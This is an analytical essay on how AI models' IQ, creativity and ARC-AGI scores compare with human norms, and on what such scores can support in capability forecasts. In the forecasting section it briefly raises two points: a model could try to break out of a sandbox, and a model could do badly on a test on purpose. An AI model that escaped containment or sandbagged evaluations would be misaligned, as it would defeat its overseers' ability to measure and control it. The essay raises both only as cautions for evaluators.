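Even a well-made test provides little information about differences among the highest scorers. In a representative sample of 1,000 adults, about 23 would have an IQ of 130 or more, 8 would have 136 or more, and only one would have 145 or more. The difference between 136 and 145 therefore depends on a handful of people. Mensa Norway warns that its online test is no substitute for a professional one, and its *IQ testing* suggests using the online test for practice.

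Percentiles have a similar problem. All eight of GPT-4's attempts at the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking (TTCT) scored in the top 1% for originality. Only about 27 of the 2,718 people in the norm group are in that range, and the percentile doesn't show whether GPT-4 scored just above the cutoff or twice as high.

Time limits are also part of a norm. People have 25 minutes for the Mensa test, an average of 43 seconds per puzzle. Someone who could have solved three more puzzles with extra time loses about 8 IQ points. This limit has no obvious equivalent for a model, because the time a model takes depends on the hardware and on how many other people are using the model. Testers could limit how much text a model generates instead, but nobody knows what limit would correspond to 25 minutes for a person.

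Norms also go out of date. In the 1980s, the political scientist James Flynn showed that raw scores on IQ tests had been rising in many countries, by roughly three IQ points a decade. At that rate, the average person would score 106 against norms that were 20 years old. An IQ of 130 on the old norms would be 124 on new ones, a level reached by about 1 person in 18 rather than 1 in 44. More recent debate is about whether scores are falling. Knudsen (2026), in *Er generasjon Z den første generasjonen som er dummere enn foreldrene sine?*, discusses the claim that Generation Z has lower IQs than earlier generations. Old norms could therefore overstate or understate a model's rank.

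The TTCT's publisher renews its norms every ten years, but chatbots may make them go out of date sooner. If millions of people read the same suggestions for using a cardboard box, some of those uses could stop being rare long before the next update.

### What "human level" means in ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI has no IQ scale, but its makers publish human scores for comparison. The leaderboard has listed people at 98% on version 1 and 100% on version 2. These figures count different things, and version 2 is harder for people despite its higher figure.

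The 98% is one person's score on the private puzzles of version 1. The only other person who tried them got 97%, according to Chollet and colleagues, who don't say how they chose the two people. In *H-ARC* (2024), paid online workers averaged 64.2% on the public evaluation puzzles, although 790 of the 800 public puzzles in the study were each solved by at least one worker.

For version 2, *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes testing 407 people from a range of occupations. They worked individually at computers in a conference room, up to 34 at a time, for 90 minutes. They received $115 to $150 for attending, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. A puzzle stayed in the pool if at least two people solved at least one of its test grids within two tries. The 100% for humans on the leaderboard means that every puzzle met this rule, not that any person scored 100%.

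A puzzle can pass the rule even if most people can't solve it. Suppose that each person has a 20% chance of solving any puzzle, and that ten people try each one. The chance that at least two succeed is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ = 62%

The makers would keep 62% of these puzzles and could truthfully say that people had solved every puzzle in the final test, even though the average person would score 20% on it.

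Real testers did much better than that. They solved 62% of all the test grids they tried and 66% of those the makers kept. The online post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues for a lower figure on the 120 semi-private puzzles, using an estimate from a chart that about 4.8 people solved each one. If nine or ten people tried each puzzle, as ARC Prize announced, the average success rate was 53% or lower. However, Chollet and colleagues say that between two and ten people tried each puzzle. If the average was seven, the success rate would be 69%.

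When AI reached "human level" on version 2 therefore depends on how that level is defined. Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software passed the 53% estimate in December 2025. GPT-6.2's score of 95.8% is below 100%, but no person is known to have scored 100% on the semi-private puzzles either.

The same post suggests two reasons for the low human scores. Some puzzles may have several reasonable answers, in which case even an ideal solver would often miss the one in the key. The $5 reward may also have encouraged people to skip hard puzzles and look for easier ones. The models' later scores make the first explanation less likely, since a model would be unlikely to get 95.8% if many of the answers were arbitrary. It might have learned the designers' preferences from the public puzzles, but it would have to use them to predict the intended answer to almost every ambiguous puzzle.

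### People in the ARC-AGI-3 games

The testing for version 3 was similar. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants and 414 candidate games, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants. Members of the public came to a test centre in San Francisco for 90 minutes and received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they finished. Staff asked them to wrap up a game after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30. The researchers left out sessions in which people rushed through the games with little effort.

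About ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished every level. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule. On the 25 public games, players fully solved the game in 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, r11l, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35.

These counts also limit what an average person could have scored. In vc33, six of the ten players finished all seven levels, and the others completed six, three, two and none. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so those four could score at most 75%, 21%, 11% and 0%. The ten players therefore averaged at most 71%, however efficiently they played. For another game, ka59, the same calculation gives an average of at most 44%.

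| Version | Human figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | One person's score on the private puzzles |
| 1 | 64% | The average online worker's score on the public evaluation puzzles |
| 2 | 100% | Puzzles that at least two people solved, at least in part |
| 2 | 66% | Attempts at a test grid that succeeded |
| 3 | 100% | Games that at least two people finished |
| 3 | 42% | Plays of a public game that reached the end |

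On each level of version 3, ARC Prize scores a model by comparing its number of actions with that of the median person who finished the level. It stopped using the second-best person because, on at least one level, players could rule out the shortest solution with an early choice they had no way to judge. A lucky player could then set a standard that others had no fair chance of meeting.

ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. That median leaves out everyone who got stuck, so on the hardest levels the model beat the typical successful player, which is a higher standard than the typical player. For example, only two people finished the game bp35, and the baseline for its last level is the slower of those two. However, ARC Prize paid people to finish games, not to save moves, so some could probably have used fewer actions if they had tried.

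ARC Prize's scale can't show how far a model exceeds people, as the online commenter momom2 points out. GPT-6.2 scored 100.00%, and a model that needed half as many actions would get the same score. The commenter also calls the 100% human figure "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its measure to get the result it wanted. That criticism is too harsh, because ARC Prize published its selection rule and the number of people who finished each public game.

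### Rare among people, common among models

Norms affect creativity scores more directly, because many tests define originality as rarity. In an invented example, a test asks for uses for an umbrella and gives an originality point for any answer that fewer than 5% of the reference group gave. Two of the 1,000 people in that group suggest hanging it upside down as a lampshade, so a model that suggests this in 700 of 1,000 runs earns the point each time.

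| Reference group | Lampshade answers | Share | Originality point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people | 2 | 0.2% | Yes |
| 1,000 runs of the model | 700 | 70% | No |
| Both together | 702 | 35% | No |

By human norms, each of the 700 runs earns a point for originality, even though they all gave the same answer. If the testers pool the runs with the human answers, the two people who thought of the lampshade lose their points. The TTCT's scorers scored GPT-4 against human norms, so an idea that appeared in all eight of its tests would have counted as original eight times.

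Researchers disagree about how often real models repeat themselves. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto for a social media page. For 79% of model-request pairs, the answers had an average cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. Answers from different models were also similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same nine-word motto.

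Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas still had a similarity above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after this correction. In a revised version of *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues accept that their original comparison, with answers to unrelated requests, was not a matched baseline.

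Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. The 617 answers that offered a single metaphor were about as varied as an even split between two metaphors. However, answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. They also had no answers from people, who may compare time to a river just as often.

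Other studies did include people. In *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), Wenger and Kenett gave creativity tests to a group of models and a group of people. Individual models did well, but the models' answers varied much less than people's, even after the researchers accounted for similarities between models and differences in how people and models structure answers. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), people's first ideas covered more categories than the first ideas from separate runs of a model with default instructions. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports that models' ideas for new products were often excellent but covered a narrower range than people's.

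*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compares models from 2024 to 2026 on 25 measures of content and style. Over that period, each model's answers became more similar to one another, but not to other models' answers. Current models still tend to say similar things in different words.

### One answer, one model or every copy

A chatbot's answer can be unusual by human standards even if thousands of other people get the same one. Whether this repetition matters depends on what the answer is for. Someone planning a birthday party needs one good idea and loses nothing if strangers use it too. For that purpose, it makes sense to compare a typical answer from the model with a typical answer from a person.

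A company looking for its next product needs many different ideas to choose from. If 70 of a model's 100 answers are the same, the company has at most 31 ideas, and asking a second model may add fewer than the company hopes. The fair comparison for this purpose is between 100 answers from the model and one answer from each of 100 people. A magazine editor who receives 1,000 stories written with chatbots would want to compare all of them, whichever models the writers used, with 1,000 stories that people wrote alone.

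When researchers claim that a model is more creative than people, they usually treat each run as a separate person. Running one model 500 times is more like asking one person the same question 500 times and wiping their memory in between. The runs give a precise estimate of that model's average score and show how much it repeats itself, but they don't form a population that researchers can rank against 500 people.

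Changing the instructions can also make a single model's answers more varied. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, telling a model to answer as various creative people increased the variety of its ideas, and telling it to answer as various ordinary people increased it further. Schaeffer and colleagues also got more varied answers by changing the prompt. This approach may have limits. In *IDEAFix* (2026), prompts made individual ideas rarer, but models from different companies still favoured similar digital and technological solutions. Researchers comparing a model's variety with people's should therefore report results for several prompts, including the plain one most users would type.

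## Whether creativity scores predict creative work

A model can rank above most people on a creativity test and still write dull stories. A test has predictive validity if high scorers also do better creative work, and researchers have to measure this separately in people and in models.

### A weak link in people

Schapiro and colleagues cite correlations of 0.17 to 0.22 between divergent thinking scores and self-reported creative achievement. The lower figure comes from a 2024 meta-analysis by Said-Metwaly, Taylor and colleagues, *Divergent Thinking and Creative Achievement*, and the higher one from a 2008 meta-analysis by Kyung Hee Kim. One common measure of achievement is a questionnaire covering ten fields, from music to cooking. Each field has eight statements, ranging from having no training to winning awards or publishing work (Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues, 2021, *How Is Intelligence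 Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?*). Most people score low and a few score very high.

A correlation of about 0.2 says little about any one person. If the test scores and the achievements both followed bell curves, it would work out like this:

| | No link | Correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected achievement of someone at the 84th percentile on the test | 50th percentile | 58th percentile |
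| Chance that the higher scorer of two random people has achieved more | 50% | 56% |
| Number of the top 100 achievers among the 100 highest scorers, out of 1,000 people | 10 | 17 |

A school that used such a test to pick 100 of its 1,000 pupils for a gifted programme would miss 83 of the 100 who went on to achieve the most, though it would still do better than a lottery. A researcher with thousands of participants could use the scores to compare groups, because individual errors mostly average out.

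Intelligence tests are no better at predicting creative work. Karwowski and colleagues pooled 117 correlations from 30 studies and found an average correlation of 0.16 between intelligence and creative achievement. They point out that a test takes minutes while a creative achievement takes years or decades, and that motivation and personality also matter.

How researchers score the test may also affect the result. In *Do dimensional psychopathology measures relate to creative achievement or divergent thinking?*, a short version of the Torrance test correlated with creative achievement at 0.15 under manual scoring, which could be chance. The correlation was 0.32 when raters used the consensual assessment technique, which relies on their own sense of what is creative. But the margins of error overlap so much that the difference between the two correlations could also be chance.

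### Torrance's follow-ups and their critics

E. Paul Torrance's own follow-ups found much higher correlations, including 0.38 to 0.58 after 22 years. Kim (2011), who defends the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking (TTCT), gives a correlation of 0.33 between TTCT scores and creative achievement, which is still higher than for other divergent thinking tests.

The psychologist John Baer thinks the follow-ups show much less than that. He notes in *How Divergent Thinking Tests Mislead Us* (2011) that most of the evidence comes from the same three groups of pupils, at two elementary schools and a high school in Minneapolis. Decades later, the former pupils reported their own accomplishments and ambitions, often by making lists. The TTCT also asks for lists and gives points for long ones. People who readily give long answers could therefore score high as children and report many achievements as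 adults, and the two scores would correlate even if these people were no more creative than anyone else.

Baer would rather have experts judge things people have made. In one of his own studies, 50 eighth-graders listed unusual uses for an object and also produced creative work in four areas. Their scores on the uses task correlated with the experts' ratings as follows:

- stories: 0.34
- mathematical word problems: 0.19
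- equations: 0.09
- poems: 0.08

These correlations average 0.18, almost exactly what the meta-analyses found for self-reported achievement, although Baer reads them as showing little connection. With only 50 pupils, each correlation could also be off by nearly 0.3 in either direction. A later study by Han with 109 participants is better evidence for Baer's view, since none of its six divergent thinking scores predicted performance on any of three creative tasks.

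Baer wrote the article for a debate in which he argued one side, and his conclusion, "I think we just don't know," is milder than his title. He objects more generally that people's creativity in one field barely predicts their creativity in another. If he is right, no single test, however well designed, could predict creativity in poetry, mathematics and painting alike.

### Four tests and seven benchmarks

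Baer asked for large studies that compare test scores with actual creative work in several fields. Schapiro and colleagues ran such a study on 55 chatbots. Running the models cost about $150, far less than testing people, because other groups had already published scores for the models' creative work.

Three of the four tests were the Divergent Association Task (DAT), its variant with a cue word (the CDAT), and 30 items from the Remote Associates Test (RAT). In the fourth, the Parallel Association Chain Evaluation (PACE), the model gets a starting word and produces chains of 20 words, each associated only with the word before it. One chain began *rock, stone, pebble, beach, sand, hourglass, time*. Software measures each word's average distance from all the earlier words in its chain, and greater distances earn a higher score.

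The researchers compared the test scores with seven benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Task | How answers get their scores | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Creative Writing | Requests from users | Users pick the better of two answers | 54 |
| EQ-Bench Creative Writing | 32 prompts on humour, romance and other themes | Claude Sonnet compares the answers | 35 |
| Mazur Creative Writing | A short story with required elements | Several models mark each story | 21 |
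| Hivemind | Repeated answers to one open question | Software measures how much they differ | 25 |
| NoveltyBench | Repeated answers to one request, such as "Tell me a riddle" | A formula rewards good answers that don't repeat earlier ones | 27 |
| Kombine | New concepts made from unrelated things | Distance measures and judges' marks | 20 |
| LiveIdeaBench | A research idea based on one keyword | A panel of models marks each idea | 28 |

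Only the Arena scores come from people's preferences. The samples are also small for this kind of analysis, and many of the models are closely related.

### Taking out general capability

A strong model tends to do well at everything, so almost any hard test will seem to predict creative writing. Schapiro and colleagues therefore report two figures for each test and benchmark. Validity, as they use the word, is the plain correlation between the two across models. Specificity is the correlation that remains after they remove general capability from the benchmark:

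1. They fit a straight line that predicts each model's benchmark score from its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam.
2. They subtract the prediction from the model's actual score.
3. They correlate the creativity test with what is left.

A test can't always reach a specificity of 1, even if it predicts the benchmark perfectly. The Arena scores correlate at 0.87 with MMLU-Pro, so capability accounts for 0.87² = 76% of the differences between models and leaves 24%. A perfect test would match the Arena scores exactly, including the 76%, and its correlation with the remainder would be

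√(1 − 0.87²) = √0.243 ≈ 0.49

For a test with validity v and a benchmark that correlates at R with capability, Schapiro and colleagues prove that

|specificity| ≤ v√(1 − R²) + |R|√(1 − v²)

On the Arena benchmark, a test with a validity of only 0.49 could in principle have a specificity of 1, if it measured only the part of the Arena score that capability doesn't explain. So high validity and high specificity are partly competing goals when the benchmark depends heavily on capability.

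The same method gives a rough figure for people, with intelligence in place of capability. If a is the correlation between the test and intelligence, then

specificity = (v − aR) / √(1 − R²)

*The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking* (Gerwig, Miroshnik and colleagues, 2021) puts a at 0.25, based on 112 studies. With v = 0.22 and R = 0.16, the specificity is (0.22 − 0.04) / 0.987 = 0.18. With v = 0.17, it is 0.13. These inputs come from different samples, but they suggest that intelligence explains only a little of the weak link between creativity scores and creative work in people.

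### What the tests predicted

Each cell in this table gives the validity, then the specificity. An asterisk marks a result that would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no link.

| Benchmark | DAT | CDAT | PACE | RAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 0.49*, 0.39* | 0.00, 0.01 | 0.71*, 0.41* | 0.62*, 0.15 |
| EQ-Bench | 0.76*, 0.53* | 0.04, 0.01 | 0.71*, 0.30 | 0.44*, 0.08 |
| Mazur | 0.61*, 0.68* | 0.29, 0.39 | 0.76*, 0.52* | 0.51*, 0.28 |
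| Hivemind | 0.30, −0.01 | 0.25, 0.31 | −0.05, 0.07 | −0.24, −0.12 |
| NoveltyBench | 0.06, 0.08 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.10, 0.17 | −0.02, −0.01 |
| Kombine | 0.69*, 0.32 | −0.06, −0.26 | 0.70*, 0.22 | 0.58*, 0.14 |
| LiveIdeaBench | 0.23, 0.20 | 0.05, −0.04 | 0.44*, 0.28 | 0.23, 0.07 |

The DAT's correlations with the three writing benchmarks remained significant after the researchers controlled for general capability. They are surprisingly strong for a test that asks only for ten nouns, and far higher than the 0.17 to 0.22 found in people. The comparison with people is loose, though, because models differ enormously in size and training, and because writing a story is much more similar to the test than a creative career is.

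The RAT's correlations with writing mostly disappeared once general capability was controlled for, so Schapiro and colleagues call it a stand-in for general capability. Part of the problem may be that the test is too easy. At least a dozen models got 28 or 29 of the 30 items right, which makes it hard to tell the strongest ones apart by their RAT scores.

No test had a significant specificity on Kombine or LiveIdeaBench. With at most 22 models in that analysis, the researchers could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.56 or more on LiveIdeaBench, so they may have missed a moderate link with scientific ideas.

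The DAT result also calls for caution. The figures in the table average three ways of measuring the distance between words. With GloVe alone, the standard method for the DAT, the specificity drops to 0.29 on Arena and 0.31 on EQ-Bench, and only the Mazur result remains significant.

MMLU-Pro also does little to distinguish the most capable models. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all scored between 87% and 89% on it, though they differ considerably on other tasks. Some of what the researchers count as specific to creativity could therefore be general capability that MMLU-Pro did not measure.

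The DAT rewards unusual vocabulary, and a model that grades stories might reward it too, whether or not readers enjoy it. The DAT's correlation with writing was lowest on Arena, where people judge the writing. This is consistent with model judges rewarding unusual vocabulary but doesn't confirm it, because each benchmark covered a different set of models.

Even when a correlation is real, predictions about particular models can be far off. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have the same MMLU-Pro accuracy (87%) and almost the same DAT score (89.7 and 89.6), but on EQ-Bench Claude scored 1991 and GPT-5 scored 1301. Claude Sonnet is the judge on EQ-Bench, which may favor Claude, but Arena's human voters also preferred the Claude model.

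The best evidence that the DAT measures something useful may come from an experiment that Schapiro and colleagues cite. Researchers identified which of a model's internal weights mattered for divergent thinking and amplified them. This raised the model's DAT score, and people also judged its longer writing to be more creative. The result suggests that the same weights affect both, which a correlation across 55 models can't show.

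### The same good list every time

None of the four tests significantly predicted how varied a model's answers were, not even the DAT, in which the model has to list words that are as different as possible. The DAT measures variety only within one list, so a model can get a high score by giving nearly the same list every time.

GPT-5.4, the top scorer, put *quasar* in 39 of its 40 lists at a temperature of 1, and in all 40 at a temperature of 2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used *justice* in every list at every temperature. But a model can score well without this much repetition. Cohere's Command R+ ranked 14th of the 55 models and used 351 different words in 40 lists, while GPT-5.4 used 98.

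Much of the repetition seems to come from instruction tuning, the training that turns a program that continues text into a chatbot that follows requests. Schapiro and colleagues compared five models before and after this training. The average DAT score rose from 77.4 to 81.4, but the average number of different words a model used across 40 lists fell from 296 to 97. After tuning, Llama 3.2 3B used only 13 different words in all 40 lists. It gave nearly the same list each time, so its score of 84.0, well above the human average of 78.4, is in effect the score of one list.

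Schapiro and colleagues call this pattern "jagged creativity": a model can be good at producing one unusual answer but bad at producing many different ones. The lists show this clearly, but the benchmark correlations are weaker evidence. With 25 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be significant, so the DAT's correlation of 0.30 with Hivemind could still reflect a modest real link. The researchers also had to estimate the Hivemind scores from published ranges. Those estimates could be off by up to 0.05, which is a lot when the scores run only from 0.11 to 0.23.

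The greedy algorithm, which keeps adding the word furthest from those it already has, shows even more clearly that a high DAT score doesn't require any ability to write. Starting each time with a random noun from a list of about 42,000, it averaged 94.1 over 120 runs, compared with 81.1 for the models and 78.4 for people. (The human figure uses GloVe only, while the other two average three embeddings. On GloVe alone, the 55 models average about 84.5.)

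The algorithm's score doesn't affect the correlation with creative writing, which was calculated only from language models, but it does show that the correlation depends on how the models get their scores. Schapiro and colleagues suggest that a model could use a memorised list of distant words, an internal procedure like the greedy algorithm, or a general ability to connect distant ideas. Only the last should help it write. If developers started training models to do well on the DAT, the first two would become more common and the correlation could disappear.

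### Research ideas before and after the work

Unlike a story, a research idea is unfinished when a judge reads it, because somebody still has to find out whether it works. In an earlier study, experts rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had people carry out the ideas.

They randomly assigned 43 researchers an idea from either an expert (19 ideas) or a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (24 ideas). All the ideas were new ways of prompting language models. The researchers didn't know where their idea had come from, and they could change details of the experiments but not the method itself. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and each wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers, also without knowing the source. These are the average scores out of 10,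 before and after the work:

| | Human ideas | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on every measure. They ended up below the human ideas, but that difference could easily be due to chance when each idea counts once. It is significant on most measures only if each of the 181 reviews counts as separate evidence, but reviews of the same paper aren't independent. The evidence that the AI scores fell more than the human scores is much stronger, with p-values between 0.001 and 0.025.

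The initial ratings also did little to predict how individual ideas would turn out. The correlation between overall scores before and after the ideas were carried out was 0.16 for the human ideas and −0.09 for the AI ideas. With so few ideas, only a correlation above about 0.4 would have been distinguishable from chance, so a modest link is still possible.

Part of the explanation is that the first reviewers had to guess how the experiments would turn out. One wrote that an AI idea would be exciting enough to publish "if the experiments show significant improvements". Reviewers of the finished papers could see the results, and they noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that few of the first reviewers had considered. Some AI ideas also involved more work than anyone could finish in three months. Six called for people to evaluate the results, and the researchers used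 automatic scoring instead. Leaving those six out did not change the conclusions.

People who got AI ideas spent about 19 fewer hours on them, which could have hurt the results. But they knew their topics slightly better, and reviewers gave both groups' code the same average mark for quality. A bigger limitation is that the experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated it with a newer model and human researchers doing the work.

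Newer studies address parts of the question but differ on where research by AI falls short. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compared AI and human papers in economics and found that the AI papers were 2.23 standard deviations worse in the quality of their ideas and 0.90 worse in execution. *IdeaTaste* (2026) found that in the field of AI, models' proposals trailed human papers mostly on execution. The execution gap was 8 points for proposals that resembled a human paper and 15 for those that didn't. Reviewers also flagged 86% of the models' proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the human papers, so their opinion of AI may have affected their marks.

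*HindSight* (2026) checks whether an idea resembles papers that researchers published later, instead of relying on opinions about its future. Across 200 ideas, those that a language model had rated more novel tended to match later papers less well. The model may overrate ideas that only sound new. But the method gives no credit for an idea that nobody has tried yet, so truly novel ideas would produce the same result.

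Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, suggest another reason why early ratings predict so little. The idea in a published paper is rarely the one the researchers started with, because they revise it as results come in. Si and colleagues had to forbid such changes to keep the comparison fair, so researchers may have been unable to fix some ideas that failed. Li and Chen also had a judge compare 26 ideas, in the form researchers had carried out, with rewritten, untested versions. The judge rated the untested version higher in ten cases. Those ten ratings were not necessarily mistakes, since the untested versions might have worked better.

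Current models can test their own ideas, which makes the first rating less important. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each proposed 50 ideas for improving an AI system and wrote the code to try them. The best of each model's 50 beat the original solution. The experiment didn't compare these ideas with human ones, and one success in 50 is weak evidence of how good the typical idea is, but someone who can run all 50 only needs one that works.

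## What the scores can support in capability forecasts

Governments and AI companies have to choose safety measures before they know what the next models can do, so they rely on forecasts. Four questions matter most:

- whether models can invent methods and not only apply known ones
- whether they can speed up AI research
- whether they can do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as their developers intend
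- whether they can help someone produce dangerous science, such as a new pathogen

All four concern what a model is able to do, not what it is inclined to do. In one setup, ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write and run its own code in a sandbox, an isolated space meant to contain a program, and saw no evidence that the model tried to break out. That observation is about inclination, and nobody could have inferred it from the game score. Creativity and reasoning scores bear only on ability, and even there a low score can mislead, because a model could do badly on purpose.

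### How well a trend line predicted ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a good test of forecasting from scores because the best result rose from under 1% to over 60% in less than six months. *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) reported a score of 0.26% for frontier AI on 25 March. The scoring rule became more generous on 14 April (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*, 2026). Using the newer rule, the *ARC-AGI-3* technical paper gives the best score at launch as 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78% on 9 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness on 2 September.

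ARC Prize described the harness in similar terms in the spring and in September, but didn't confirm in either description that every setting stayed the same, so I treat the three scores as roughly comparable.

Suppose that a forecaster in July had only the first two scores, which are 106 days apart, and wanted to predict the score 55 days later. A straight line adds the same number of points per day:

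7.78 + (7.78 − 0.50) × 55/106 = 11.6%

Exponential growth multiplies the score by the same factor per day:

7.78 × (7.78 / 0.50)^(55/106) = 32%

An S-shaped (logistic) curve, which accounts for the 100% limit on scores, gives 27%. The actual score was almost twice the highest of these forecasts.

Choosing other dates gives wildly different answers. In Karten, in *Continual Harness*, the best verified score on 30 June was 1.5%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July. These are the forecasts for 2 September from different pairs of scores:

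| Scores used | Straight line | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March and 30 June | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| 25 March and 9 July | 11.6% | 32% |
| 25 March and 24 July | 40% | 117% |
| 9 July and 24 July | 90% | Over 1,000% |

The record also depends on which models ARC Prize had tested by a given date. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Anthropic's Fable-class models scored around 20%. Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June, so it may already have been able to score about 20% that month, when the official record was still 1.5%. If so, some of July's apparent leap came from a delay in testing.

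The scoring formula makes progress look more sudden too. Later levels count for more, and a model reaches them only by finishing the earlier ones. Suppose that a game has six levels, and that a model has the same chance p of finishing each level it reaches, always in as many moves as the median person. Its expected score is

(p + 2p² + 3p³ + 4p⁴ + 5p⁵ + 6p⁶) / 21

| Chance of finishing each level | Expected score |
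|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 8.9% |
| 90% | 64% |

These expected scores are close to the real ones from March, July and September, even though the chance of finishing a level rises by 40 points each time. Real models also lose points for wasted moves, so the percentages on the left aren't estimates of their abilities. The example shows only that steady improvement on single levels can produce a large jump in the total score.

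It doesn't explain the whole leap, because the second 40-point rise in the chance of finishing a level took about half as long as the first. A forecaster who had extended the first rise in a straight line would have predicted a chance of about 71% for September, and therefore a score of 26%.

### Predictions made in advance

People who followed the benchmark closely did not forecast much better than the trend lines. In the spring of 2026, traders on Manifold, a play-money forecasting site, gave a 16% chance of a human-level score that year (*Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?*). One commenter put it below 1%. In another Manifold market, *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?*, traders gave a 52% chance that some model would score 50% before 2027. Both happened in September, if we count the 99.9% that GPT-6 Astra scored using its company's memory features.

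One surprise doesn't prove that 16% was a bad estimate, since events with a 16% chance should happen about one time in six. These were also small markets.

Chollet's forecast came closer. Users in a forum thread to which intenex contributed quote him as predicting in February 2026 that ARC-AGI-3 would last "about one year", or less if companies targeted it. GPT-6 Astra, with its memory features on, scored nearly 100% a little over five months after the benchmark's launch. The forecast is hard to judge because it depends on whether companies targeted the benchmark, and outsiders can't see what they train on.

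Alberto's July newsletter, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, came closer still. Alberto wrote that extending the line on the chart would put saturation at the end of 2026, and suggested that reaching 50% would depend more on better scaffolding (software around the model) than on higher intelligence. OpenAI's experiment with memory settings, published later that month, supported that suggestion. The newsletter was less accurate about human scores, which it put reliably above 90%. OpenAI estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

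Before the launch, ARC Prize's staff also wrongly expected AI to keep needing many more moves than people even after it could solve the games. With its memory features on, Astra used 51.7% fewer moves per level than the median successful person. ARC Prize now describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern, in which a model that understands a game's mechanics usually plays about as efficiently as people.

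Scores on the first version of the benchmark had also jumped unexpectedly. In a December 2024 statement reproduced by Willison (2024), Chollet noted that OpenAI's GPT models had taken four years to rise from 0% to 5%, and then o3 scored 75.7%. Anyone who had extrapolated from those four years would have badly underestimated o3's score.

The 2025 forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* still made the same argument about the second version, using the 3% score as part of a case against very near-term artificial general intelligence (AGI). Models passed 89% on ARC-AGI-2 in June 2026. That removes one of the post's reasons for its conclusion about AGI, but doesn't refute the conclusion.

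Forecasts based on other measures also underestimated AI progress. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, describes predictions made that January. By early March, the prediction for how long a software task AI could complete already looked too low. The author also came to think that a prediction about papers in top mathematics journals had proved wrong, though on a closer look this was more ambiguous. So the ARC trend lines failed partly because AI progressed unusually fast in 2026.

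ARC Prize makes a stronger claim for its tests. In its launch announcement, it wrote that earlier versions had "predicted and tracked major AI breakthroughs", from reasoning models to coding agents. The claim about tracking is well supported, since scores on version 1 jumped when reasoning models arrived. But a jump that coincides with a breakthrough doesn't show that the test predicted it. To show prediction, ARC Prize would need cases in which a score rose before a separate capability appeared, and cases in which scores didn't rise and no breakthrough followed.

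### Unsolved games and solved theorems

One case counts against the second half of that requirement. By the end of July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open since the 1970s, yet the same model scored 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3.

In a network of points joined by lines, a cycle is a route that returns to its starting point without repeating any other point or line. The outlines of a cube's six faces, for example, are cycles that together cover each edge exactly twice. The conjecture is that every network has a set of cycles that covers each line exactly twice, as long as no single line's removal would split a connected part in two. Networks that can be drawn on a flat page without crossings are easy, because the outlines of the regions in the drawing usually form such a set. The difficulty is in networks that can't be drawn this way.

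A low score on puzzle games didn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't do original mathematics. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, which would severely hamper any long piece of work. intenex also quotes an estimate from a note on ARC Prize's scorecard that the model would have scored about 30% with the newer settings. The model also finished Pokémon FireRed and won a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. Those games are more familiar in style and explain more of their rules, so they are weaker tests of exploration.

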